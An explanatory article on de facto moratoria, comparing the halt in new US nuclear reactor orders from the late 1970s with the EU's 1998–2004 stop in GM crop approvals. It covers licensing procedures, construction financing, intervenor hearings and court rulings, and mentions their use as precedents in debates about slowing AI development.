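# De facto moratoria without bans: US nuclear power, European GMO approvals and the lessons drawn for AI

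## What a de facto moratorium is

A de facto moratorium is a lasting stop in new approvals or orders of a technology that no law prohibits. The United States had one, or something close to one, in nuclear power. Electricity companies stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, and more than thirty years passed before anyone began to build another. The European Union had one in genetically modified (GM) crops, which it stopped approving in 1998 and began approving again in 2004.

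People who debate whether governments could slow the development of AI cite the two cases because the stops came about without a ban. Some see a model in them: among the lessons of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power by a group that researches the future of AI, are that technological development is not inevitable and that messy regulation can slow a technology dramatically or even stop it. Others see a warning, and the same study gives them material, with an estimate that the American stop costs tens of billions of dollars a year and thousands or tens of thousands of early deaths a year from the air pollution of coal and gas plants. (The estimate assumes that reactors would have taken over a fifth of US electricity generation, and the higher death toll assumes that they would have replaced coal.)

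### The definition and its test

A de facto moratorium is easiest to distinguish from a legal ban, because the law still allows projects to be approved. Nuclear power is illegal in Austria and Denmark, so a company that asked to build a reactor there would be refused on legal grounds. In the United States, a utility could still apply to build one in 1985 or 1995, and the regulator had rules for deciding the application.

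A declared pause is a stop that an authority or the developers themselves announce, usually with an end date or a condition for ending it. The European case comes close to this. In June 1999 the governments of Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg stated in writing that they would act to have new GM authorisations suspended until the EU had rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The EU itself adopted no such suspension. According to Hansard (1999), the British environment minister Michael Meacher told Parliament a week after the statement that the legal service of the Council, where national ministers meet, had ruled out a moratorium suspending the existing law. The German minister Jürgen Trittin still expected a de facto moratorium, "though legally-speaking we cannot call it that", as Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999) quoted him.

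An approved product may be missing from shops because few people want it. This is not a moratorium, because no authority is holding the product up. The EU has approved a good deal of GM food, but many European food retailers choose not to stock it, as the European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) noted. European livestock farmers, meanwhile, buy large amounts of imported GM soy as feed. Regulation may still have contributed to the lack of demand for GM food, since the Commission thought that the EU's labelling rules might be one reason for the retailers' choice.

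A stop counts as a de facto moratorium, then, if it meets four conditions:

1. No law or formal decision prohibits the technology.
2. Companies are applying for approval, or would apply if they saw a reasonable chance of success.
3. Approvals or orders stop for years.
4. The cause lies in procedure, cost or legal risk, and not in missing demand.

A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel considered most of these points in the European case, after the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a complaint in 2003. The EU categorically denied that any moratorium existed, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a case summary from the US trade representative's office. The panel disagreed. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the panel called the moratorium "general" because it covered every application pending in August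 2003, and "de facto" because nobody had formally adopted it. The panel also classed it as a procedural decision to delay final decisions, rather than a decision that the products were too risky. There were also plenty of applicants. The complaint named 27 products, and the panel found undue delay in the handling of 24.

The condition about cause is much harder to establish for American reactors, and it is the main dispute in that case. Orders could have stopped because buyers lost interest or because rules and lawsuits pushed the price beyond what they would pay. Telling these apart would require knowing how many reactors utilities would have ordered without those rules, which nobody could observe. AI Impacts blames safety regulation, which the federal regulator kept tightening, sometimes while plants were under construction, and speaks of "almost a de facto moratorium". The World Nuclear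 Association, the industry's trade body, instead emphasizes in its country profile *Nuclear Power in the USA* that gas-fired plants looked like the better investment and that reactor projects had often run late. Gas probably explains the length of the stop better than its beginning, since the wave of gas plants the association describes, some 270,000 megawatts, dates from 1992 to 2005.

### How an American reactor got its licence and its money

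A company that wanted to build a reactor in the 1970s needed two federal approvals, one after the other. It first applied for a construction permit from the Atomic Energy Commission or, from 1975, its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's 2002 brochure *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the process. The application must include a preliminary safety analysis, an environmental review, financial and antitrust statements, and an assessment of whether the power is needed. NRC staff examine the design and the site, and an independent committee of reactor experts reviews the staff's work. A board of one lawyer and two technical experts then holds a public hearing, which the law requires for every construction permit.

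The permit allows the company to build the plant but not to run it. During construction the company completes the final design and applies for an operating licence, which the NRC grants only if the plant meets all safety and environmental requirements. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, a hearing is not automatic at this stage, but people whose interests the licence might affect can request one. A utility therefore spent most of its money between the two approvals, based on a preliminary design and without knowing for certain that it would get the second. Since 1989 the NRC has also offered a combined licence, a single approval to build and operate a reactor.

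An intervenor is a person or group that the board admits as a party to a licensing hearing, usually to oppose the project or to change it. Any member of the public may submit a statement for the record, but an intervenor can also present evidence and question the company's witnesses, and the board has to address the points it raises. The nuclear engineer Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry, notes that both licensing steps were legal processes open to people who did not want the plant (Lochbaum (2014), in *Nuclear Licensing*). Opponents could therefore contest the same reactor twice, the second time when it was nearly finished.

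Electricity customers ultimately paid for the reactors. Most reactors belonged to regulated utilities, companies with a local monopoly whose prices a state commission sets. The commission lets a utility charge enough to cover its running costs and earn a return on its rate base, the investment that the commission accepts as made for customers. If the allowed return is 10 per cent, a reactor that adds $1 billion to the rate base adds $100 million to customers' bills in the first year, plus the gradual repayment of the $1 billion. According to the World Nuclear Association, utilities put the full capital cost into the rate base, including any increase caused by delays, and customers bore the risk. An overrun therefore gave a utility little reason to stop building. Utilities had much more reason to stop once state commissions began to make shareholders bear part of the cost.

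Reactor costs themselves come in two versions. The overnight cost is what a plant would cost if a company could build it at once, with no interest to pay during construction. The total cost includes that interest. AI Impacts cites a 2022 government estimate of $7,030 per kilowatt overnight for a nuclear plant and $1,201 for a gas plant (which then has to buy far more expensive fuel). At that price a reactor of one million kilowatts, a common size, has an overnight cost of about $7 billion. Suppose that the builder spends this money evenly over the construction period and pays 8 per cent interest on it. The total cost on the day the plant opens is then

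total cost = overnight cost × (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

where r is the interest rate and T the number of years. Five years of construction bring the bill to about $8.6 billion, and ten years bring it to about $10.8 billion. The extra five years cost more than $2 billion, though the plant is the same. For anyone looking for the cause of a cost increase, this is a useful distinction. A lawsuit that holds up work raises mainly the interest, while a new safety requirement that calls for more steel, concrete and labour raises the overnight cost as well.

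Utilities started building their last reactors of the boom in 1977 or 1978, depending on the count, shortly before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Construction of new reactors did not start again until 2013, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, whose two new reactors joined the grid in 2023 and 2024. By 2002 the NRC and its predecessor had issued 126 operating licences, and about 100 further plants had entered the licensing process without completing it, for what the NRC calls "various reasons". Although new projects stopped, the industry did not shrink. Another 47 reactors, all approved before 1977, came online in the late 1970s and the 1980s, and American nuclear output rose from 251 terawatt-hours in 1980 to 816 in 2024.

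### How the EU approved a GM crop

A company that wanted to sell a GM crop in the EU in the 1990s applied in one member state. *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) gave the authority there 90 days to reject the application or forward it with a favourable opinion to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The 90 days excluded any time the authority spent waiting for more information from the company. The Commission sent the file to all the other member states, which had 60 days to object, with reasons. If none objected, the first state issued its consent, and the company could sell the product throughout the EU.

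If national authorities could not settle an objection among themselves, the decision moved to the European level. The Commission then put a draft decision to a committee of member-state representatives, who voted by qualified majority. If the committee did not back the draft, the Commission had to submit a proposal to the Council, where ministers also voted by qualified majority. If they had not acted within three months, the directive required the Commission to adopt the proposal itself.

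A qualified majority is a weighted majority, in which large states count for more than small ones. Since November 2014 it has meant at least 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. In 1999 the treaty divided 87 votes among the fifteen members, from ten each for the largest down to two for Luxembourg, and a proposal needed 62. The five governments that promised to suspend authorisations held 30 of those votes, so the other ten had only 57. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against, because neither adds to the total in favour. Under the present rules a rejection also needs a qualified majority, so a proposal can be neither approved nor rejected. In 2014, for instance, 19 of the 28 members opposed a GM maize called 1507, five supported it and four abstained, and the European Commission recorded the outcome as "no opinion".

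Legally, five states could not stop an approval in 1999; they could only refer the decision to the Commission, which had a duty to approve. BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, reported that year that the Commission acknowledged "a clear legal obligation" to continue the procedure. Approvals could stop entirely only if the Commission also held back, and the WTO panel attributed the stop to acts and omissions by a group of five states, by the Commission, or by both.

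The EU approved 18 GM products between October 1991 and October 1998, according to FoodNavigator's *EU* (2005). The last crop approval came in April 1998, according to BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999). The five governments issued their declaration in June 1999. At the same meeting seven more states, including Germany and Spain, announced that they would not authorise any GMO until it had been shown to be harmless, which brought the total to twelve of the fifteen members. eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999) reproduces both texts. People close to the Council expected a gap in approvals of about two years, according to edie's news report on the meeting, *EU*, but it lasted until 2004. The WTO panel gave narrower dates, June 1999 to August 2003, because it looked only at the period before its appointment.

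Six countries also had safeguard bans in these years, which are national bans on GM crops that the EU has already approved. A government may impose one if it has new grounds for thinking the crop dangerous. *European Communities*, a legal and economic analysis of the WTO case by Howse and Horn, distinguishes these bans from the moratorium, which it describes as a political decision to grant no more approvals until stricter rules were in place. Each safeguard ban was a formal prohibition in which a government named the product and gave its reasons. A company whose application was pending in Brussels had no such document to challenge.

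## The reactor boom and the end of new orders, 1963–1978

### Reactors at a fixed price

American utilities ordered very few reactors in the early 1960s. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had helped pay for small plants that worked, but their electricity cost more than electricity from coal, and utilities did not want to risk their own money on larger ones. According to *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978), that changed in December 1963, when General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for $132 per kilowatt. Two slightly earlier reactors had cost their buyers about $180 per kilowatt even after a federal subsidy, while a coal plant cost $110 to $160. Since nuclear fuel was cheaper than coal, Oyster Creek was the first American reactor that a utility ordered simply to save money.

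General Electric sold Oyster Creek under a turnkey contract, in which the manufacturer designs and builds the whole plant, takes it through licensing and hands it over at a price agreed in advance (interest during construction was extra). Reactor manufacturers, chiefly General Electric and Westinghouse, sold 13 plants this way between December 1962 and mid-1966 and lost heavily on them. Montgomery and Quirk compare the prices of most of these plants with the AEC's later estimates of their construction costs and arrive at a combined loss of about $1.1 billion on sales of $1.25 billion. They call the figures educated guesses at best, though letters from executives at both companies also point to a loss of about $1 billion.

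By one account, General Electric's engineers expected to lose money on Oyster Creek but hoped to break even by the third plant, as they learned to build more cheaply. Westinghouse had to match the price, and both companies stopped offering turnkey plants once they saw what the plants would really cost. Montgomery and Quirk doubt this explanation for the withdrawal. General Electric stopped offering turnkey plants in June 1966, but construction labour costs, which had been rising by about 5 per cent a year, did not start rising by about 30 per cent a year until 1967. They think the manufacturers had more likely, in effect, paid for a demonstration. Once utilities believed that large reactors worked, the manufacturers could shift the risk of overruns back to them, and the utilities could pass higher costs on to their customers.

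Most of the orders came after the price guarantee had ended. Utilities ordered 7 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 29 in 1967, and only one of the 1967 orders was for a turnkey plant. They still expected to pay close to turnkey prices. Energetics' *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), written for the Department of Energy, attributes their mistake to the low turnkey prices and to optimism about economies of scale. The free-market think tank AIER (2026) describes a "bandwagon effect" and adds that utilities could commit to an experimental technology because the rate base served as "a de facto insurance policy".

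### Larger plants on unfinished designs

At the end of 1965 the country had 13 operable reactors, averaging about 60 megawatts. A typical reactor on order at the time was ten times as large. The first two large plants from the turnkey years entered commercial service only in 1968, so utilities placed the 49 orders of 1966 and 1967 without having seen one run. In 1973, at the peak of the boom, utilities ordered reactors averaging about 1,140 megawatts, while those in operation at the end of that year averaged about 540.

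Utilities moved to larger reactors so quickly because bigger coal and oil plants had always been cheaper per kilowatt, and they expected the same of reactors, but they could not check this. Energetics notes that real construction and operating costs for the earliest commercial plants became available only after utilities had ordered most of the reactors that run today.

Builders also began construction from preliminary designs, which were enough to get a construction permit. Companies whose reactors received permits between 1966 and 1970 needed about two more years on average to finalise the design so they could apply for an operating licence. Any flaw found or requirement added during that time could mean tearing out finished work. Regulators did not cause all of the rebuilding. Montgomery and Quirk cite trade-press reports from 1972 that inadequate initial design was partly to blame at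 Indian Point 2 in New York and Surry 1 in Virginia. The rush of orders also strained suppliers. In a 1970 survey of late plants by the magazine *Electrical World*, 28 had had labour trouble and 21 were waiting for their pressure vessels, the steel vessels that hold the reactor core.

The AEC's own cost estimates rose quickly. Its report WASH-1082, published as *Civilian nuclear power* (1968), put the cost of a 1,000-megawatt plant at about $135 per kilowatt. This was too low even when it appeared, since utilities already expected to pay about $155 for the reactors they ordered that year. The estimate assumed no inflation and an unrealistically low interest rate, and it left out some of the materials. A 1969 follow-up study of why costs were rising raised the figure to $250, and by January 1971 it was $350.

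Actual costs rose even further. Reactors ordered in 1966 cost about $240 per kilowatt on average, compared with an initial estimate of $125, and those ordered in 1968 cost $460, compared with an estimate of $155. These averages cover only plants completed by January 1977, so they leave out the slowest projects, which were probably the most expensive. Inflation explains part of the increase, but prices across the economy rose by only 69 per cent between 1967 and 1976.

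### Orders collapse before Three Mile Island

Orders fell to 9 in 1969 and then, although utilities now knew that reactors were becoming more expensive, rose to a second and higher peak. The main reason was that coal was becoming more expensive too. New air-quality rules made coal plants costlier to build, and a mine safety law of 1969 raised the price of the fuel. In the three years from 1972 to 1974 utilities ordered 108 reactors, more than two-fifths of all the reactors they have ordered up to 2003. The yearly figures come from the EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, a yearbook of the federal Energy Information Administration:

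| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits | Operable at year's end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 4 | 22 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 | 27 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 71 |

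(The agency's older counts differ by a unit or two in some years.)

The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 cannot have caused the collapse in orders, which had already fallen by 85 per cent between 1974 and 1975. From 1975 to 1978, utilities cancelled 37 reactors and ordered 13. The accident may help to explain why orders never recovered, and 71 of the 124 cancellations came in 1979 or later. According to the EIA's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), utilities had not begun construction on any of the reactors they cancelled before 1980, but 18 of the 40 they cancelled from 1980 to 1982 were already under construction.

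The regulator kept approving reactors, issuing 46 construction permits from 1975 to 1978, mostly for plants that utilities had ordered during the boom. But demand for new permits stopped in these years. Montgomery and Quirk, writing in January 1978, noted that reactor orders had always come in waves and left open whether this was another trough or a permanent decline. That September, after two years of work, the MIT Light Water Reactor Study Group warned in *The future development and acceptance of light water reactors in the U.S.* that the industry's mix of problems might soon eliminate light-water reactors, the type that nearly all American utilities had bought, as a practical source of electricity.

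### Less demand and dearer money

Utilities had to order reactors about ten years before they needed the power, so orders depended on forecasts of demand. In 1972 the regional councils that coordinate the American grid expected peak demand to grow by 7.7 to 9.9 per cent a year. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 raised the price of electricity and helped to push the economy into recession. Total generation, which had grown every year, hardly changed between 1973 and 1974. The councils repeatedly lowered their forecasts, to 3.2–6.3 per cent in 1977 and 1.8–4.2 per cent in 1981.

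Small changes in a growth rate make a large difference over ten years. A utility with 10,000 megawatts of plant that expects demand to grow by 8 per cent a year needs about 11,600 megawatts more within a decade. At 5 per cent it needs 6,300, and at 3 per cent only 3,400. Lowering the forecast from 8 to 5 per cent removes the need for five large reactors. Utilities also had a long queue of earlier orders. In July 1976, 134 reactors were between permit application and commercial operation, more than twice as many as the 59 in service. They would have roughly quadrupled the country's nuclear capacity.

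Financing was the other difficulty, because utilities needed to borrow more just as borrowing became more expensive. The yield on new medium-quality (A-rated) utility bonds rose from 4.7 per cent in 1965 to 10.3 per cent in 1975 and 13.4 per cent in 1980. Investor-owned companies raised $1.8 billion from outside investors in 1965 and $21.9 billion in 1980. Their profits looked healthier than they were, because accounting rules let them book a return on money tied up in unfinished plants, though they would collect it only when the plants ran. These paper earnings made up 4 per cent of the industry's net income in 1965 and 41 per cent in 1980.

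In 1965, 89 per cent of a sample of utilities had bond ratings above Baa, the level at which many institutions stop buying; by 1975 only 50 per cent did, and by 1980 only 37 per cent. Utility shares sold for 2.3 times the book value of the assets behind them in 1965, but only 0.8 times in 1975. At that price, a company gets 80 cents for a claim on a dollar's worth of assets, so selling new shares to pay for a reactor makes its existing shareholders poorer. The EIA concluded that managers had a strong incentive to build only what they had to.

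The utilities' own explanations are consistent with these figures. In the EIA study of the 100 reactors cancelled by the end of 1982, utilities cited lower demand forecasts for 52, financial constraints for 44 and regulatory changes or uncertainty for 38, and many gave more than one reason. The companies gave these reasons to commissions and interviewers, and falling demand was easier for a manager to admit than a badly run project. Cancellations may also have had different causes from the lack of new orders. But the forecasts and bond ratings do not depend on what managers said.

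Falling demand does not explain why utilities cancelled so much more nuclear capacity than other capacity. Over the same years they cancelled 110,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity but only 39 coal, oil and gas units, totalling about 23,000 megawatts. *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* attributes the difference to the fact that reactors took longer to build than coal plants, cost 30 to 100 per cent more, and had final costs that nobody could reliably predict. A utility short of cash and unsure of its demand would drop its longest and least predictable project first. Regulation contributed to all three disadvantages, so the slump by itself does not settle whether the American stop was a de facto moratorium. But the years right after 1974 are a weak example of one, since many utilities would have had little use for another reactor even under lenient rules.

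### What a delay cost

The slump also made the reactors already under construction more expensive. *Electrical World* estimated in October 1974 that 36 per cent of them had fallen behind schedule that year, mostly because utilities had decided to stretch out the work, by two years on average. This reduced the utilities' immediate spending but added to the interest they eventually had to pay.

Take a plant with an overnight cost of $2 billion, which the builder pays in equal instalments at the end of each year, borrowing at 12 per cent. The bill on completion is

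total cost = (C / n) × ((1 + r)^n − 1) / r

where C is the overnight cost, n the number of years and r the interest rate. If construction takes six years, each instalment is $333 million. The first one gathers interest for five years and grows to $587 million, the last gathers none, and all six together come to $2.71 billion. If construction takes twelve years, the instalments are half as large but gather interest for much longer, and the total is $4.02 billion. Interest makes up about a quarter of the first bill and half of the second.

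A year's delay spread over the whole project adds about $220 million. If the six-year plant is instead complete but waits a year for its operating licence, the interest on the full $2.71 billion is $325 million, excluding staff costs. Opponents who could hold up a nearly finished reactor therefore had more financial leverage than those who delayed its construction permit.

The example keeps the overnight cost fixed, but the overnight costs of real projects rose in the 1970s. Inflation raised the price of everything the builder had yet to buy, and a longer schedule gave regulators more time to add requirements. Inflation also reduced the real burden of the debt, so the true difference between the two plants is smaller than $1.3 billion. Actual schedules lengthened by almost as much as in the example, from about five years between permit application and operation for reactors that entered service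 in 1967 to nine years for those that entered service in 1976.

### The reactors that utilities finished

The end of new orders had no visible effect on electricity supply for a long time, because so many reactors were already on order or under construction. The NRC granted 51 full-power operating licences between 1980 and 1996, and the number of operable reactors rose from 70 at the end of 1978 to a peak of 112 in 1990. Nuclear output dipped after Three Mile Island, but it rose overall from 276 billion kilowatt-hours in 1978 to 577 billion in 1990.

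Nuclear output kept growing even after the number of reactors began to fall. By 2002 the United States had 104 reactors, eight fewer than at the peak, but they produced 780 billion kilowatt-hours, a third more than in 1990. Operators had learned to keep them running more of the time. The average plant produced 56 per cent of its theoretical maximum in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 90 per cent in 2002.

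## Public hearings and lawsuits in reactor licensing, 1971–1978

Getting permission to build a reactor took much longer in the 1970s than in the 1960s. Utilities that applied for a construction permit in 1966 waited 13 months on average, and those that applied in 1970 waited almost 38, according to *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979), a study of licensing by Linda Cohen, a public policy scholar at Harvard. Many supporters of nuclear power blamed the opponents who took part in hearings. *Nuclear Siting and Licensing Act (H.R. 11704 -S.2775)*, a paper on a 1978 reform bill from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, repeated the complaint that "dilatory tactics by intervenors" took up much of the time. If that was right, a few determined groups were able to delay an industry that no law prohibited.

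### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1 January 1970, requires every federal agency to consider the environment in its decisions. Before a major decision, the agency must prepare a detailed statement of the likely damage and the alternatives, including abandoning the project. An agency may still approve a harmful project, but only after weighing the harm against the benefits. Before NEPA, the AEC had always maintained that it could consider the dangers of radiation but not, for instance, the warm water that a reactor discharges into a river, and a federal appeals court had accepted this.

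The AEC took eleven months to write rules for applying the Act. Opponents of a plant under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, challenged four of them:

1. Licensing boards would consider environmental effects only if someone at the hearing raised them.
2. Nobody could raise effects other than radiation at a hearing announced before 4 March 1971.
3. If another agency certified that a plant would meet its standards, for water pollution for example, the AEC would not examine the matter further.
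4. If a plant already had a construction permit from before the new reviews, the AEC would not consider changes to it until the owner applied for an operating licence.

In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (July 1971), a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit rejected all four of the AEC's limits on environmental review. Licensing boards had to check the staff's environmental review even when nobody contested it, because there would not always be an opponent with the knowledge and money to do so. The AEC could not simply rely on another agency's certificate that a plant met environmental standards, since damage within the legal limit could still outweigh the plant's benefits. Nor could it delay its review until the operating licence, because changing a finished plant costs so much that the AEC would probably tolerate the damage. It therefore had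 to consider changes during construction, and consider "very seriously" whether to halt the work in the meantime.

The AEC had cited a national power crisis in its defense. The judges ruled that delay and cost did not excuse an agency from following the Act's procedures. They ordered the AEC to rewrite its rules but did not close any plants or withdraw any permits.

The AEC now had to review every reactor that was operating, under construction or in licensing. Cohen's sample contains 72 reactors that utilities had applied to build since 1966 and that still had no operating licence at the end of 1971. That count leaves out identical second units at the same site and plants that were already running, so the ruling probably affected well over 70 reactors.

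Licensing slowed after *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*. The AEC issued only four construction permits in 1971, and in June 1972 Congress, worried about power shortages, allowed it for about a year to issue temporary operating licences without the environmental review. Wikipedia's article on the case is wrong, however, that licensing halted completely for eighteen months. Such a halt would have lasted until January 1973, but Cohen counts nine construction permits and six operating licences in 1972, excluding identical second units. (The EIA's yearbook counts eight construction permits.)

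### A contested hearing, step by step

In January 1969 the utility Consumers Power applied to build two reactors at Midland, Michigan. The case went through every stage of the process. Rehnquist (1978) recounts it in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the Supreme Court opinion that ended the case.

After the regulator accepts an application, it publishes a notice, and anyone who wants to become a party has thirty days to file a petition to intervene. Two groups, Saginaw and Mapleton, intervened against the Midland plant.

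An intervenor lists its contentions, the specific points it disputes, and the licensing board admits only those it can resolve for the plant in question. An objection to a regulation itself is "generic" and belongs in a separate rule-making procedure. When a group filed 223 contentions against Duke Power's McGuire plant in North Carolina, the board admitted about a dozen. Another intervenor, Saginaw, filed 119 contentions on environmental issues alone.

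Before the hearing, the parties can demand documents and written answers from each other, a process called discovery. Saginaw sent more than 300 questions to the independent committee of reactor experts and tried to question its chairman under oath. The board refused these requests.

At Midland, the board heard the safety issues first because the staff did not finish its environmental statement until March 1972. Saginaw chose not to attend the last hearings, held that May and June, and the board then granted the permit.

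The losing side could go to an appeal board, then to the commissioners, who could decline the case, and then to a federal court of appeals. The appeal board upheld the Midland permit, and the commissioners declined to review it. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the environmental statement was defective because it had not examined energy conservation as an alternative to the plant. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in April 1978, more than nine years after the application.

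Opponents could cause little delay through the early steps of petitions, contentions and discovery, because these could run while the staff was still reviewing the plant. They could cause more by raising a point that sent the staff back to its analysis, by prolonging the hearing after the staff had finished, or by winning in court, which could stop work on a plant that already had its permit. At Bailly, on the Indiana shore of Lake Michigan, opponents argued that construction would lower the groundwater under a neighbouring dunes park. The permit took 45 months, the dispute reached the Supreme Court, and construction stopped several times, although the plant eventually won approval.

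Cohen cites an estimate that a full intervention against a construction permit cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Of the 92 construction permit cases decided before 1977, only a third had well-funded intervenors, and 18 per cent had no intervenors. At Duke Power's Catawba plant, a group without a lawyer agreed to a shortened hearing and asked the board to take note of some journal articles on radiation. The rules of evidence did not allow this, so the group could not present its material.

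### Seabrook

At Seabrook, New Hampshire, the main dispute concerned cooling water. The Public Service Company of New Hampshire wanted to cool two reactors with seawater and return it, much warmer, to the Atlantic through a tunnel. It needed approval from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as well as a permit from the NRC. The NRC issued the permit in July 1976, while the EPA's approval was still provisional. That November the EPA's regional office withdrew its approval, and early in 1977 the NRC's appeal board suspended construction. The head of the EPA restored the approval in June, and work resumed that summer. The policy magazine *Regulation* called this a "regulatory shuttlecock" between federal agencies, which had halted construction for more than half a year. After opponents successfully challenged the EPA's procedure in court, the NRC stopped work again for a few weeks in 1978.

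Other opponents had given up on hearings. The Clamshell Alliance, a coalition of New England anti-nuclear groups formed in 1976, organised an occupation of the Seabrook site in the spring of 1977, and police arrested 1,414 people. The protest made Seabrook nationally known, but the dispute over water caused the long halt that year.

### What the Supreme Court took away

The Supreme Court decided the Midland case together with one about Vermont Yankee, a reactor that had received its construction permit in 1967. When its owner applied for an operating licence, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, wanted the board to consider the effects of reprocessing spent fuel and disposing of the resulting waste. The board refused. The AEC then decided to settle the question for all reactors. It held a two-day hearing in February 1973, without discovery or cross-examination, and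 in 1974 adopted a table of fixed values for the fuel cycle's environmental effects, for use in each plant's cost-benefit analysis.

In 1976 the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule because it thought these procedures inadequate. In response, the NRC stopped issuing any construction permits or operating licences that August, and resumed three months later under revised guidelines. This brief but general halt also held up plants that nobody had contested, including the Tennessee Valley Authority's plant at Hartsville, Tennessee.

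In 1978 the Supreme Court reversed the lower court, with all seven participating justices in agreement. An agency that makes a rule must announce its proposal, let people comment in writing and explain the result. Rehnquist wrote that agencies may add procedures to these, but that courts may require them to do so only in extremely rare circumstances. He reasoned that if judges decided afterwards which procedures would have been best, agencies would protect themselves by holding a full trial-like hearing on every rule. NEPA did not change this, since it adds only the procedures in its own text.

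In the Midland case, the justices held that the regulator did not have to investigate every alternative an opponent mentioned. Opponents who wanted it to examine a new idea had to offer some evidence. Energy conservation was such an idea, since few people in government had thought seriously about it before the oil shortages of 1973.

The decision removed one means of delay but left the duties from Calvert Cliffs in place. Courts could still overturn a rule that the evidence did not support, and the justices sent the fuel-cycle rule back for that kind of review. The ruling came too late to rescue the reactor market, which had already collapsed.

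### How much delay the hearings caused

The most direct test is *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979), a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) study that compared planned with actual dates. In 24 projects that had recently received construction permits, licensing had taken on average 10 months longer than the NRC's 21-month target. Safety and environmental questions were the most common cause of delay, and public participation had delayed six of the projects.

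Ehrlich puts the average delay from public participation at about six months, roughly the same as the delay from safety and environmental questions, with some overlap between the two. This is hard to reconcile with the count of six projects, because those six would have lost an average of two years each if the six-month figure covers all 24. The figure may cover only the projects concerned, or include informal objections that never reached a hearing. Even if it is correct, six months is a modest delay in a process of ten or eleven years. Ehrlich estimates that saving 18 months would cut a reactor's capital cost by 9 per cent, so saving six months would cut it by about 3 per cent.

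The longer delays came after the permit. Ehrlich examined 84 reactors under construction in August 1977, which were on average 26 months behind their original schedules:

| Cause of delay | Months per reactor | Share of all delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower forecasts of demand | 7.1 | 27% |
| Financing | 5.0 | 19% |
| Regulators, courts and referendums | 5.0 | 19% |
| Project management | 4.7 | 18% |
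| Labour and materials | 2.0 | 8% |
| Unexplained | 2.3 | 9% |

Ehrlich attributes about 80 per cent of this delay to the private sector, which slightly favours the government because the figure includes the unexplained part. The NRC's actions account for only about two months per reactor. Hearings on operating licences, where a delay would have cost utilities most, rarely held up a plant. One exception was Diablo Canyon in California, where an almost finished reactor stood idle while the NRC reviewed the danger from a nearby earthquake fault.

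The method probably understates the influence of regulation. It measures delay against the official target, so it misses time that regulators had already built into the schedule. Permits generally took about three years in the 1970s, up from one to two in the 1960s. Ehrlich also concedes that uncertainty about licensing may have made financing harder, though a New York state study found that investors paid no less for nuclear utilities' securities than for coal utilities'.

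The Office of Technology Assessment, another advisory body to Congress, provided similar evidence in *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984). It considered the regulatory process more unpredictable than necessary, but noted that several utilities had recently kept to their budgets and schedules under the existing procedures. Hearings therefore did not inevitably make plants late or expensive.

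Cohen tested the complaint about obstruction with a statistical model of the time between application and permit:

licensing time = 15.1 months + effect of the application year + effects of the issues raised

The estimate of 15.1 months is for an uncontested application from 1966. For one from 1970, the estimate is 13.7 months longer, or 28.8 months. Four of the five uncontested cases from that year took between 26 and 30 months, and the fifth took 37, mainly because the AEC needed 26 months to assemble a licensing board. If intervenors raised the risk of accidents as an issue in a 1970 case, the estimate rises by another 11.2 months, to 40.

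There is no sign that procedural disputes, such as claims of bias or arguments over subpoenas, lengthened licensing. They came up in 94 per cent of the cases with well-funded intervenors, but their estimated effect is minus 3.7 months, with a standard error of 2.9. If intervenors were using obstruction to delay licensing, these disputes should have had the largest effect. Disputes about the form of the environmental review added 6.4 months, and disputes about quality assurance, evacuation and security plans added 7.1.

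By Cohen's count, boards also ruled against intervenors on 108 of 143 issues. Intervenors lost all 18 disputes about accidents because the boards classed these as generic. Yet accidents were the issue associated with the longest delays.

Cohen's explanation is that the regulator shared the opponents' doubts. Boards could have excluded accident questions from the start but allowed them, and the staff prepared its case more carefully when opponents were present. The causation may also run the other way, with intervenors raising accident questions at plants that already worried the staff. At Catawba, the staff and board were themselves concerned about the emergency core cooling system, which floods the reactor core if the normal cooling fails.

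The dispute over that system is also the best example of how intervention could work indirectly. Opponents questioned the system's reliability in one licensing case after another and won none of them, but the AEC then held separate hearings on the question and wrote new standards for all commercial reactors. Consolidated Edison shut down its Indian Point 1 plant in New York rather than pay for the system. When another utility claimed in 1974 that intervenors had nothing to contribute, an appeal board replied that they had been the first to raise many of the substantial safety and environmental issues.

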